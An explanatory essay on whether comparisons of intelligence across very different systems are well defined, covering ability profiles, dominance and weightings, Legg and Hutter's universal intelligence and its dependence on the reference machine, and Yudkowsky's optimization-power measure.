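# Is "more intelligent than humans" well defined for very different kinds of systems?

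## What it means to call one system more intelligent than another

Teachers call some pupils more intelligent than others, and biologists make similar comparisons between species. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have also made them about machines. Much of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether some AI system is, or soon will be, more intelligent than humans. Writers on the subject call a machine that matches people in every area an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one that far exceeds them a superintelligence. Both terms make sense only if a machine's intelligence can be compared with a person's.

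It is unsettled whether calling one system more intelligent than a very different one is a determinate claim, meaning one with a definite true-or-false answer that does not depend on an arbitrary choice. "Everest is higher than Mont Blanc" is determinate, but "chess is better than tennis" probably is not. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disputes about AI to a disagreement over which of these examples "more intelligent than" resembles. Those they call realists think intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree, and will say without qualification that X is more intelligent than Y. Pluralists think it is many capacities with no common measure, and the strictest pluralists reject comparison across systems as a category error. People in between say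 that X is more intelligent at a specific task.

### Five candidates

A person, a chimpanzee, a chess program, a large language model and a bacterial lineage form ten pairs, and it is easy to say which system is more intelligent in only some of them. A large language model is a program that writes text after training on a great deal of it. A bacterial lineage is a line of descent that can evolve resistance to a drug, although no cell in it works anything out.

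Nearly everyone ranks the person above the chimpanzee. Most people also rank the person above the chess program, because the person can do more kinds of things. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. The person and the language model are harder to rank, since each does better at some things and the balance shifts with every new model. Hardly anyone has a ready answer for the chimpanzee and the chess program. Many would say that bacteria don't belong in the comparison at all. Oldenburg and colleagues describe what follows from including them. If every strategy that helps an organism adapt counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent in its own niche, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another.

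It is also somewhat unclear what is being compared. In the case of bacteria, it could be the cell or the lineage. Good (1962) noticed the same difficulty with machines, writing that if they communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. The problem now arises in practice with language models, because they receive tests and give answers through other software, called a harness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that this has an awkward result, which they liken to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

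### Profiles, weightings and orders

An ability profile is a list of a system's scores, one for each ability or task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, both since superseded. It gives each model up to ten points in each of ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. The table adds a third system, invented for this report as a comparison.

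| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 5 |
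| Total | 27 | 57 | 55 |

One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it leads in seven domains and ties in the other three. GPT-5 therefore ranks higher overall however the domains are weighted, as long as each has some positive weight.

GPT-5 and the invented system each score higher than the other on at least one ability, so ranking them requires a weighting, a choice of how much each ability counts towards the overall score. With equal weights, GPT-5 wins by 57 to 55. If memory storage counts double, the invented system wins by 65 to 57.

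How to combine the scores is also a choice. *A Definition of AGI* adds them up. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same data but also calculates geometric means, which multiply the scores together and take a root, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. A single zero would make the result zero, so the paper sets a minimum score of one in a million. Applied to the ten totals above with equal weights, this method gives GPT-5 about 15 per cent and the invented system about 54. With a minimum of one in a hundred, GPT-5 would get about 39.

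Dominance alone gives a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, such as GPT-5 and the invented system. Choosing a weighting and a combining rule gives each system a single number. This produces a total order, in which any two systems can be compared, as any two people can be compared by height.

Even dominance depends on the list of abilities, and it becomes rarer as the list gets finer. An adult who could do everything that Hendrycks and colleagues test for would earn full marks in all ten domains and so dominate GPT-5. Yet they also say that current AI systems are "far smarter on some specific tasks" than educated people. Their scale stops at ten points, so it doesn't record how far a system exceeds that level. Removing this limit could end the adult's dominance, and splitting an ability in two can have the same effect. Chess programs beat the best players even after giving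 up material at the start. Komodo, for example, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura from two pawns down in 2020. But *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position that a human player can see is drawn and that Stockfish, another very strong program, evaluates as winning for White. The program is ahead if the profile has a single line for "chess", but neither side dominates if "winning games" and "judging blocked positions" are separate lines.

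"More intelligent than humans" also requires choosing which humans to compare against. Burnell and colleagues propose their own list of ten faculties and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They say a system that scores above the sample's median on all ten matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately but need not be true for all ten together, since someone who is below the median at reasoning may be well above it at social cognition. If the faculties varied independently, a system just above every median would do at least as well on all ten as only about one person in a thousand (one half to the tenth power). If they were perfectly correlated, it would do at least as well as half the sample. The real correlations lie somewhere in between, and their strength greatly affects how many people such a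 system matches on every faculty.

### Rankings and scales

Calling one system "twice as intelligent" as another requires a scale with equal units and a zero that means none of the quantity. A ranking is not enough, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show the gaps between the runners. Running times have both equal units and a true zero. Temperature in degrees Celsius has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10. IQ has neither. Psychologists assign it by a person's place among other people, with the average set at 100, and they would not defend the claim that an IQ of 140 is twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70.

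In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with an absurdly high IQ of 6,455. According to a reader's summary of the book (2020), he suggested that such a machine might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions, with little other ability.

Speed is easier to compare than other aspects of intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the book's three forms of superintelligence: running faster, combining many smaller intellects, and thinking better. "Ten times" has a plain meaning for speed, because someone who ran at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. The post finds no obvious way to multiply the quality of thinking by a number.

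Many people forecast that machine intelligence will grow exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that anyone who draws such a curve must be able to order intelligences along the vertical axis. The forecast also requires more than an order, because if we know only which points are higher, we can stretch or squeeze the axis to turn the same history into a straight line or a curve that flattens out. "Intelligence is growing exponentially" therefore needs the same kind of scale as "twice as intelligent", whereas "each model is more intelligent than the last" needs only an order.

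### How a comparison can fail

Two well-informed people might be unable to agree on whether a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a chess program. There are at least three possible reasons, and it matters which one applies.

There may be no fact of the matter about which of two systems is more intelligent. Whether Vienna is "further away" depends on the starting point, and "more intelligent" may similarly depend on how different abilities are weighted, with nothing in the world to determine the right weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold this view about overall intelligence. They argue that for any scoring model, there is another about as plausible that gives a very different result.

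Or the words may be vague. Nobody can say exactly at what height a man becomes tall, but a man of two metres is clearly tall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object that the phrase "human-level" is vague. This is the milder of the two objections, because vagueness makes only the borderline cases unclear.

Or there may be a fact of the matter that nobody can measure, like the number of fish in the Pacific this morning. Burnell and colleagues give several reasons to expect this with AI. A test meant for one faculty may measure another, or the system may have seen the answers in training. A system can also get very different results when it repeats a task. And they find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition, so two systems might well differ in metacognition today without anyone being able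 to show it.

Better tests help only with the last of these problems. If a word is vague, someone has to define it more sharply, and if a weighting is missing, someone has to choose one and state it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a useful distinction between two parts of the work of Hendrycks and colleagues. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory came from research on people, while AI researchers later chose how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight the domains and what should count as a pass. Even if the theory fits human test results well, it does not follow that memory storage should count for a tenth of the total.

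### Intelligence, power and danger

Arguments about superintelligence often conflate intelligence, power and danger. Intelligence, on most accounts, has to do with how well a system uses information to reach goals. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes by any means. Danger is the harm something can do to a specified victim under specified conditions, regardless of its intelligence.

The slide is understandable, because in humans the three have gone together. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains, since its muscles and teeth are unremarkable. In the text as Edge published it, intelligence includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as "book-smarts". The publisher's description of his 2014 book adds a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more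 on people than on the gorillas themselves. That comparison is about power, which Bostrom attributes to intelligence. But intelligence doesn't always bring power. A chess program plays far better than any human and has no influence beyond the board.

Showing that a system is dangerous does not show that it is intelligent, or the reverse. A pathogen, such as a disease-causing microbe, may kill a great many people without having a plan or a belief, and public health bodies rate pathogens for danger without assessing their intelligence. A lack of intelligence can also be dangerous. José Hernández-Orallo, who wrote *The Measure of All Minds*, argues on the Cambridge Blog that an autonomous machine needs intelligence to foresee the consequences of its actions and to learn what other people value, so the nearer worry is "supersilly robots". Danger also depends on who is exposed to it, since a microbe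 that is deadly to one species may be harmless to another. Oldenburg and colleagues list danger among the relational properties that a pluralist might study in place of intelligence.

### The definitions of Good and Bostrom

The modern dispute starts from two definitions. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, gave the earlier one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". The first step of this argument only requires a machine that surpasses every engineer at designing machines, even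 if it is very bad at other activities, such as writing poetry.

In 2014, Bostrom defined an intellect as superintelligent if its cognitive performance is far better than humans' "in virtually all domains of interest". Erler and Müller (2025) quote this definition in *AI as IA*, along with his remark that it leaves open how the machine works and whether it is conscious. They also mention his separate category of domain-specific superintelligence, and give as examples Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi.

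Neither definition mentions a scale. Good requires the machine to beat people at every activity by a wide margin, which is dominance with a margin added. Bostrom requires the same in "virtually all" domains, which amounts to near-dominance. Erler and Müller's own gloss on superintelligence, as general human intelligence and then "more of the same", suggests a single quantity, but it is not part of the definition they quote. Good plainly thought in terms of profiles. In the collection of his remarks at organism.earth, he gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.

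Both definitions have problems. Taken literally, Good's is impossible to satisfy, since nobody can far surpass a competent player at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. *Superintelligent*, a 2016 encyclopedia entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, fixes this by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each domain. Bostrom's "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest, and his standard of comparison varies. Wilks (2019) cites another version, which Bostrom concedes is vague, where the machine has to outperform "the best current human minds" in many very general domains, which is much harder than outperforming humans.

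Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom writes as though intelligence could be measured on a single scale. In passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, a machine starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, and later matches all of humanity combined. But he says the machine starts below that baseline "on any reasonable metric", which requires only that the reasonable metrics agree on this, not that one of them is the right one.

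The two definitions may disagree, as with the chimpanzee and the chess program, and then they don't settle which system is more intelligent. There are four views about such cases. The first is that a single formula, universal intelligence, ranks every possible agent by its average success over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The second measures a system by how unlikely its results are, meaning how small a share of the possible outcomes would have been at least as good by the system's own preferences. The third, held by pluralists, is that anyone can construct such a ranking and each one is only a choice. The fourth is that a large enough gap needs no exact scale, so a claim of superiority can be plainly true even if nobody can say by how much.

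## The case for one formula that ranks every agent

A test built for one kind of system often fails on another. For example, some human intelligence tests include mental arithmetic and memory for digits, both of which any cheap computer does perfectly. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argue that using a separate test for each kind of system works for children and adults, but not for systems with very different senses, speeds and surroundings. They wanted a measure that would apply to "everything from a fly to a machine learning algorithm". A relative score like IQ would not work, because some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and the distribution shifts as technology advances.

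If such a measure existed and were not an arbitrary choice, it would place any two systems on one scale, and "more intelligent than" would be as well defined as "higher than".

### Deriving the formula

Legg and Hutter distilled a collection of expert definitions into their own, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part precisely.

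An agent is anything that receives signals and sends signals back. Formally, it is a rule, π, that gives the probability of each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. The rule could describe a computer program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, and it does not specify how the agent works inside.

An environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. For example, the agent might guess how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and win a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will learn this after a while and change its guess.

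The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent receives with every observation. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they could not assume that every agent understands language. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but can give it a treat when it gets the trick right. The environment determines what earns a reward, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal.

When rewards are added up, the ranking of two agents can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose a steady agent earns 0.9 in every round, while an explorer earns 0.2 in each of the first 80 rounds and 1.0 in every round after that. The steady agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual remedy is to give later rewards less weight, but someone has to choose how quickly the weight falls. To avoid that choice, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose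 rewards can never add up to more than 1, so each environment has its own time preference built in. The agent's expected total reward in an environment, V, lies between 0 and 1.

The formula covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8 nearly everyone expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. The right answer on an intelligence test is 10, and a measure that favours simple environments gives higher scores, on average, to agents that reason this way.

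*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The mathematics doesn't require Occam's razor either, because the weights need a finite sum, and countless other sets of weights also have one.

Simplicity also needs a measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. The program has to run on a particular computer, called the reference machine. This machine must be universal, meaning it can imitate any other computer when given a suitable translating program.

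Complexity is different from difficulty. An intricate environment that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex, but also very easy. The formula uses complexity, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the sum over all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter argue that this formula ranks simple agents sensibly. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward outranks one that acts at random. It also outranks Deep Blue, because Deep Blue can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run exactly, gets the highest score. It gives each computable environment it might be in a starting weight of 2^(−K), updates the weights as observations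 arrive, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

They give no score for humans. They raise the possibility that a person would not score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. Someone who accepts the formula still doesn't know how people rank against machines.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

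Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and Agent B's is 0.3 and 0.9. If the maze has complexity 2 and the card game complexity 5, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A's score is then 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228, and B's is 0.3/4 + 0.9/32, or about 0.103. Swapping the two complexities reverses the ranking.

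| Complexity of maze | Complexity of card game | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.228 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.234 |

Both agents behave exactly as they did before the swap. A much smaller change would also have been enough, because A wins if the maze is simpler by even one bit, and B wins if the two are equally complex.

A different reference machine can cause such a swap because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A built-in command for drawing grids shortens the program for a maze, and one for shuffling shortens the program for a card game. In an extreme case, the reference machine produces the game of chess whenever its program begins with a 1. When the program begins with ten zeros, the machine skips them and runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. This machine is universal, since it can run any program with ten extra bits. But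 chess now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of one half, while all other environments together weigh less than a thousandth. On this machine, Deep Blue easily outranks the program that keeps a table.

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translating program of some fixed length, so a string's complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant. For a string with a complexity of a billion bits, a constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters.

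Universal intelligence, however, weights each environment by 2^(−K), so a change of c bits in K multiplies or divides the weight by 2^c. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the theorem in this form for the closely related probabilities of strings, so a string's probability on one machine always lies between two fixed multiples of its probability on the other. Within those limits, one weight can rise while another falls. In the example, no complexity changes by more than 3 bits, so the theorem holds with a constant of 3, yet the ratio of the weights goes from 8:1 to 1:8. A constant of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would allow such a ratio to change by a factor of 2^200. The simplest environments have the largest weights, and for them the constant may be bigger than the complexity itself.

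Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) finds the same weakness in AI researcher François Chollet's measure, which also relies on program length. An "allegedly innocent additive constant" makes its result depend heavily on the chosen language.

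### What Leike and Hutter proved

Hutter later helped show how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe their results as "entirely negative". They use a slightly broader class of environments and count later rewards for less. They consider every weighting of the environments that corresponds to some universal machine. Each weighting gives every environment a positive weight, and the class includes one environment where the reward is always 1 and another where it is always 0, so all scores lie strictly between 0 and 1.

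One of their theorems concerns a fixed weighting. AIXI, using the same weighting, gets the highest score, and an agent that minimises reward with equal skill gets the lowest. No agent that a computer can run gets either score exactly, but such agents can come arbitrarily close to any score that any agent obtains, including these two. An agent can get close to the highest score by storing AIXI's first k actions in a table and then doing anything at all, provided k is large enough that later rewards count for almost nothing.

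Leike and Hutter get their other results by changing the weighting. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, and any ε > 0, there is a weighting under which the agent scores within ε of the maximum. The proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior, which gives a very large weight to one particular environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but once the agent departs from it, the environment never gives any reward again.

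AIXI can also score near the bottom if either its own weighting of environments or the measure's weighting is chosen badly. AIXI uses its own weighting to judge what environment it is probably in. For any measure and any ε, some choice of this internal weighting leaves AIXI within ε of the lowest possible score. If AIXI is left unchanged, then for any ε there is a weighting for the measure under which AIXI scores at most ε while the maximum is at least 1 − ε. This weighting puts nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. The proof uses only AIXI's first action, so it also applies to any other agent whose first action is fixed.

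If agents have a finite lifetime, there is even a weighting that gives them all the same score. The machine that defines this weighting scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way, so nothing the agent does during its life affects what it receives.

These theorems show that such weightings exist, but not that anyone would have a good reason to use them. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind the dogmatic prior and the scrambled actions should count as unnatural. But the theorems rule out an invariance theorem that would protect agents in general from such weightings.

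Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence, also favors short programs. There is a theorem that, for a sequence a computer could generate, changing the reference machine changes the limit on the method's errors only by a constant. The method sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can correct its mistakes. An agent may never get that chance. If it starts out convinced that opening a certain door is disastrous, it won't open the door and won't learn that it was wrong.

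### Restricting the measure to natural machines

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose a reference machine with chess built in, and that the measure should use a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's number of internal states and symbols. *On a measure of intelligence* mentions a similar idea, a fixed language with as little built-in information as possible. Either rule would exclude the most extreme examples, but many small machines would remain, and which of two environments counts as simpler could still depend on the machine chosen.

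Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine mathematically. He measured how easily universal machines can simulate one another by the length of the translating programs, and looked for a stable distribution over machines. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such distribution exists.

Another proposal is to start with a machine that seems reasonable and admit only machines with short translating programs to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the choice to the starting machine. Their figures also suggest that some dogmatic machines would pass. Running the reasonable machine on a dogmatic one takes only about 10 extra bits when ε is one in a thousand. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of the reasonable machine and the favoured policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has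 a very short description.

Averaging over all universal machines, instead of picking one, still requires someone to decide how much each machine counts. Young (2026) studies such averages for sequence prediction in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. He proves that a weighted average over all universal machines is equivalent to the weighting of a single universal machine, and that every single machine's weighting is equivalent to some average. Averaging therefore does not rule out any single machine's weighting.

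Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives up on a neutral reference machine and uses language models instead for a practical test, so that human culture determines what is simple. This convention is reasonable, although it could favour systems that share the culture. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice "beyond a theoretical nuisance". They also mention the choice as a gentle way to direct the measure towards the world we live in, which treats the reference machine as a weighting that people choose for a purpose.

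Naturalness probably settles some comparisons. If one agent is far ahead in nearly all simple environments, it is hard to see how any ordinary programming language could rank it lower. The table-keeping program and the random agent may be such a pair. Naturalness helps much less with agents A and B, where one bit can decide which ranks higher, and a person and a language model may be more like A and B.

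### Accepting a relative measure

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", one that depends on the choice of machine. Perhaps intelligence is relative too, and there is nothing wrong with that. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) discusses a different measure, which depends on the domain of inputs and outputs, and calls this relativity "not a defect". Whether A is more intelligent than B relative to a given machine does have a definite answer.

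According to *Realism about the external world*, researchers in the mathematics of program length deal with the arbitrary choice of universal machine by proving only theorems that hold for every such machine. The difficulty is that hardly any rankings of agents would survive the same rule. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so even dominance, the natural candidate because it doesn't depend on weights, would not rank any agent above another.

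GPT-5 dominated GPT-4 on a list of ten domains, for example. Suppose for simplicity that each model always responds the same way to the same history, and take the first situation in which they would act differently. One environment leads up to that situation, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as GPT-4 would and no reward to any other agent. This environment can be specified by adding a little to the description of the situation, so it belongs to the class, and GPT-4 does better in it. Some universal machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, so GPT-4 outranks GPT-5 on that machine. The same construction works for any two agents that don't score identically everywhere, so each outranks the other on some machine.

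A shorter list of environments would restore dominance. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", which would presumably exclude an environment that rewards imitating GPT-4. They note that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. It would also require someone to decide which tasks interest humans. They describe their own use of the score as "not literal". They take from it the idea of a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence, but don't calculate where any system lies on it.

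### Uncomputability

Nobody can calculate Υ, even for an agreed reference machine, because no program can work out K in general. A program can find shorter and shorter descriptions of an environment, but it can't always tell whether a still shorter one exists.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they instead defined it as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

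This is a good reply to the objection that an uncomputable quantity is meaningless. Given a reference machine, the score exists even if no one can compute it, just as there is a number of fish in the Pacific even if no one can count them. But the difference between defining the score and measuring it matters for close comparisons. Practical tests have to use a sample of environments and a computable substitute for K, and a one-bit error would be enough to misrank A and B.

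### Programs and their interpreters

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that it makes no sense to rate software by itself, because what a program does depends on the hardware or other interpreter that runs it. The same string of bits might play chess on one machine and produce gibberish on another. Bennett writes f1 for the software, f2 for its interpreter and f3 for the world in which it pursues its goals. Its success is f3(f2(f1)), so a claim about f1 alone depends on an unstated f2. He calls the belief in free-standing software minds "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind from body, and cites Leike and Hutter's results as an illustration.

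He is right about programs, but the π in Legg and Hutter's formula describes the behaviour of a whole running system, whatever it runs on. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) explicitly assigns measured intelligence to an algorithm and its hardware together. Specifying the hardware would not solve the problem of the reference machine, though. Changing the weighting inside AIXI changes its behaviour, much as a different interpreter changes what a program does. But AIXI can fall to the bottom of the ranking even when only the measure changes and its behaviour stays exactly the same.

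Bennett's objection has more force against everyday comparisons. People who say "this model is more intelligent than a person" often don't specify the harness, tools and computing time, all of which can affect what the model does. Genewein and colleagues point out another ambiguity. AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training method together. An already trained model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same data.

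Bennett instead describes mind, body and environment together, using statements that are true or false of states of the world. He equates intelligence with learning efficiently from examples. He showed in earlier work that the best strategy is to choose the least restrictive rule that fits the examples, because that rule is the most likely to work in new cases. This result assumes that all tasks expressible in a given vocabulary are equally likely. He defends the assumption by arguing that any other distribution would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But the vocabulary determines which tasks are counted, so weights that are equal in one vocabulary may be unequal in another. His upper limit on intelligence avoids this problem by allowing every possible statement. He says no system that people could build would reach that limit, because they can build only systems with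 finite vocabularies.

### Reward from outside

Universal intelligence gives every agent the same aim of collecting reward. This suits a program designed to maximise a reward signal better than it suits people and chimpanzees, who will score badly if they get bored and stop pressing the buttons, however capable they are. An animal may also fail because it never worked out what the experimenter was rewarding. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward-based tests don't separate solving a task from learning what the task is.

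In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier version of their paper, Legg and Hutter (2006) discuss whether reward should come from inside the agent or from its environment. They note that some human reward seems to be built in, like the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which would make the measure meaningless. They think the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent, but for convenience they make this system part of the environment.

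The formula ranks AIXI first and an equally skilful agent last, because that agent minimises reward. The second agent is AIXI with the rewards inverted, and Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. An agent with some unrelated aim will score well only if pursuing that aim happens to bring in reward. The formula can therefore compare the competence of agents that seek reward, but to compare systems with different aims, we have to judge each by its own preferences, as measures of optimization power do.

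## Measuring a system by how unlikely its results are

An agent that doesn't care about reward may still be very good at getting what it wants. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, proposed a way to measure this skill. In his post *Optimization*, he imagines rearranging the atoms of a Toyota Corolla at random. Almost none of the arrangements would be vehicles, and fewer still would suit a driver as well as the Corolla does, so its designers must have found one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. His measure depends on how small that fraction is and ignores how the designers' minds work, so it would apply in the same way to a computer program or an ant colony.

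The AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum similarly define intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like "an immense search space". Yudkowsky quotes their definition in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*.

### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky sets out the calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, and find the share, p, that are at least as good as the outcome it reached. Its optimization power in bits is then

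OP = log₂(1/p)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power. An outcome in the best millionth counts as about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of possibilities that the outcome must fall within.

Suppose a system sets ten switches and prefers to have as many on as possible. Only one of the 1,024 possible settings has every switch on, so that result scores 10 bits. With nine on, 11 settings are at least as good, and the score falls to 6.5 bits. With five on, 638 settings are at least as good, and the score is 0.7 bits.

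Unlike universal intelligence, this measure gives the same credit to AIXI and to an equally skilful agent that minimises reward when they hit equally small targets. Bits also have equal units and a natural zero. A system scores zero when every possible outcome is at least as good as the one it achieves.

However, a high score is evidence of skill only if the system keeps getting such scores, because a single one may be luck. Random settings of the ten switches score the full 10 bits once in 1,024 tries, and random outcomes in general score up to about 1.4 bits on average.

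### Choosing the outcomes and the baseline

The score depends on what counts as a possible outcome. If a chess game can only end in a win, a draw or a loss, and each counts equally, a win is worth 1.6 bits whether the opponent is a beginner or the world champion. Counting every possible final position would give the same win a different score. Someone also has to choose when to look at the outcome, or how to combine scores from different moments. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* calls this choice "yet another free parameter".

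The outcomes also need probabilities, and the score depends on which ones we choose. Suppose a machine makes cubes with sides of up to a metre, prefers small ones, and makes one with a side of half a metre. If all side lengths are equally likely, this cube is in the best half of outcomes and scores 1 bit. If all volumes are equally likely, it is in the best eighth and scores 3 bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post from 2023, uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of doing at least this well if the system did nothing or took some standard action. This fits many everyday cases. One commenter on the post notes that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a default distribution can reflect that. But the commenter also thinks that finding the right distribution is "the entire problem".

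The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. For example, one machine might put ten numbered parcels in order on a shelf, while another opens a safe with 10,000 possible combinations. There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten parcels, so if every outcome is equally likely, the sorter's result is less likely and it ranks higher. But if the delivery driver happens to leave the parcels in order one day in eight, while the safe's owner always spins the dials at random, the sorter's result is more likely and it ranks lower. A third baseline is what a person could do in a minute. A person might order the parcels nine times out of ten but have time to try only 20 combinations, so the sorter would rank lower here too.

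| Baseline | Sorter | Safe-opener |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 21.8 bits | 13.3 bits |
| What usually happens without the machines | 3.0 bits | 13.3 bits |
| What a person could do in a minute | 0.2 bits | 9.0 bits |

Yudkowsky thinks people often use a human baseline without noticing. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he writes that they give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard. He suggests this is one reason many people at the time saw no progress in AI.

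No baseline can reverse the order of two systems that have the same preferences over the same outcomes. If A's result is better than B's, every outcome at least as good as A's is also at least as good as B's, so doing at least as well as A can't be more probable than doing at least as well as B under any baseline. The baseline can decide the ranking only when the systems have different aims or circumstances, or when someone adds up their scores over several tasks. Comparisons between very different kinds of systems usually meet at least one of these conditions.

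### Working out what a system prefers

Any exact sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion. A mind that wanted that sequence and could control the coin would score 30 bits for producing it. But if we can invent preferences after seeing the result, even a rock would score highly, because we could say it wanted to be exactly where it is.

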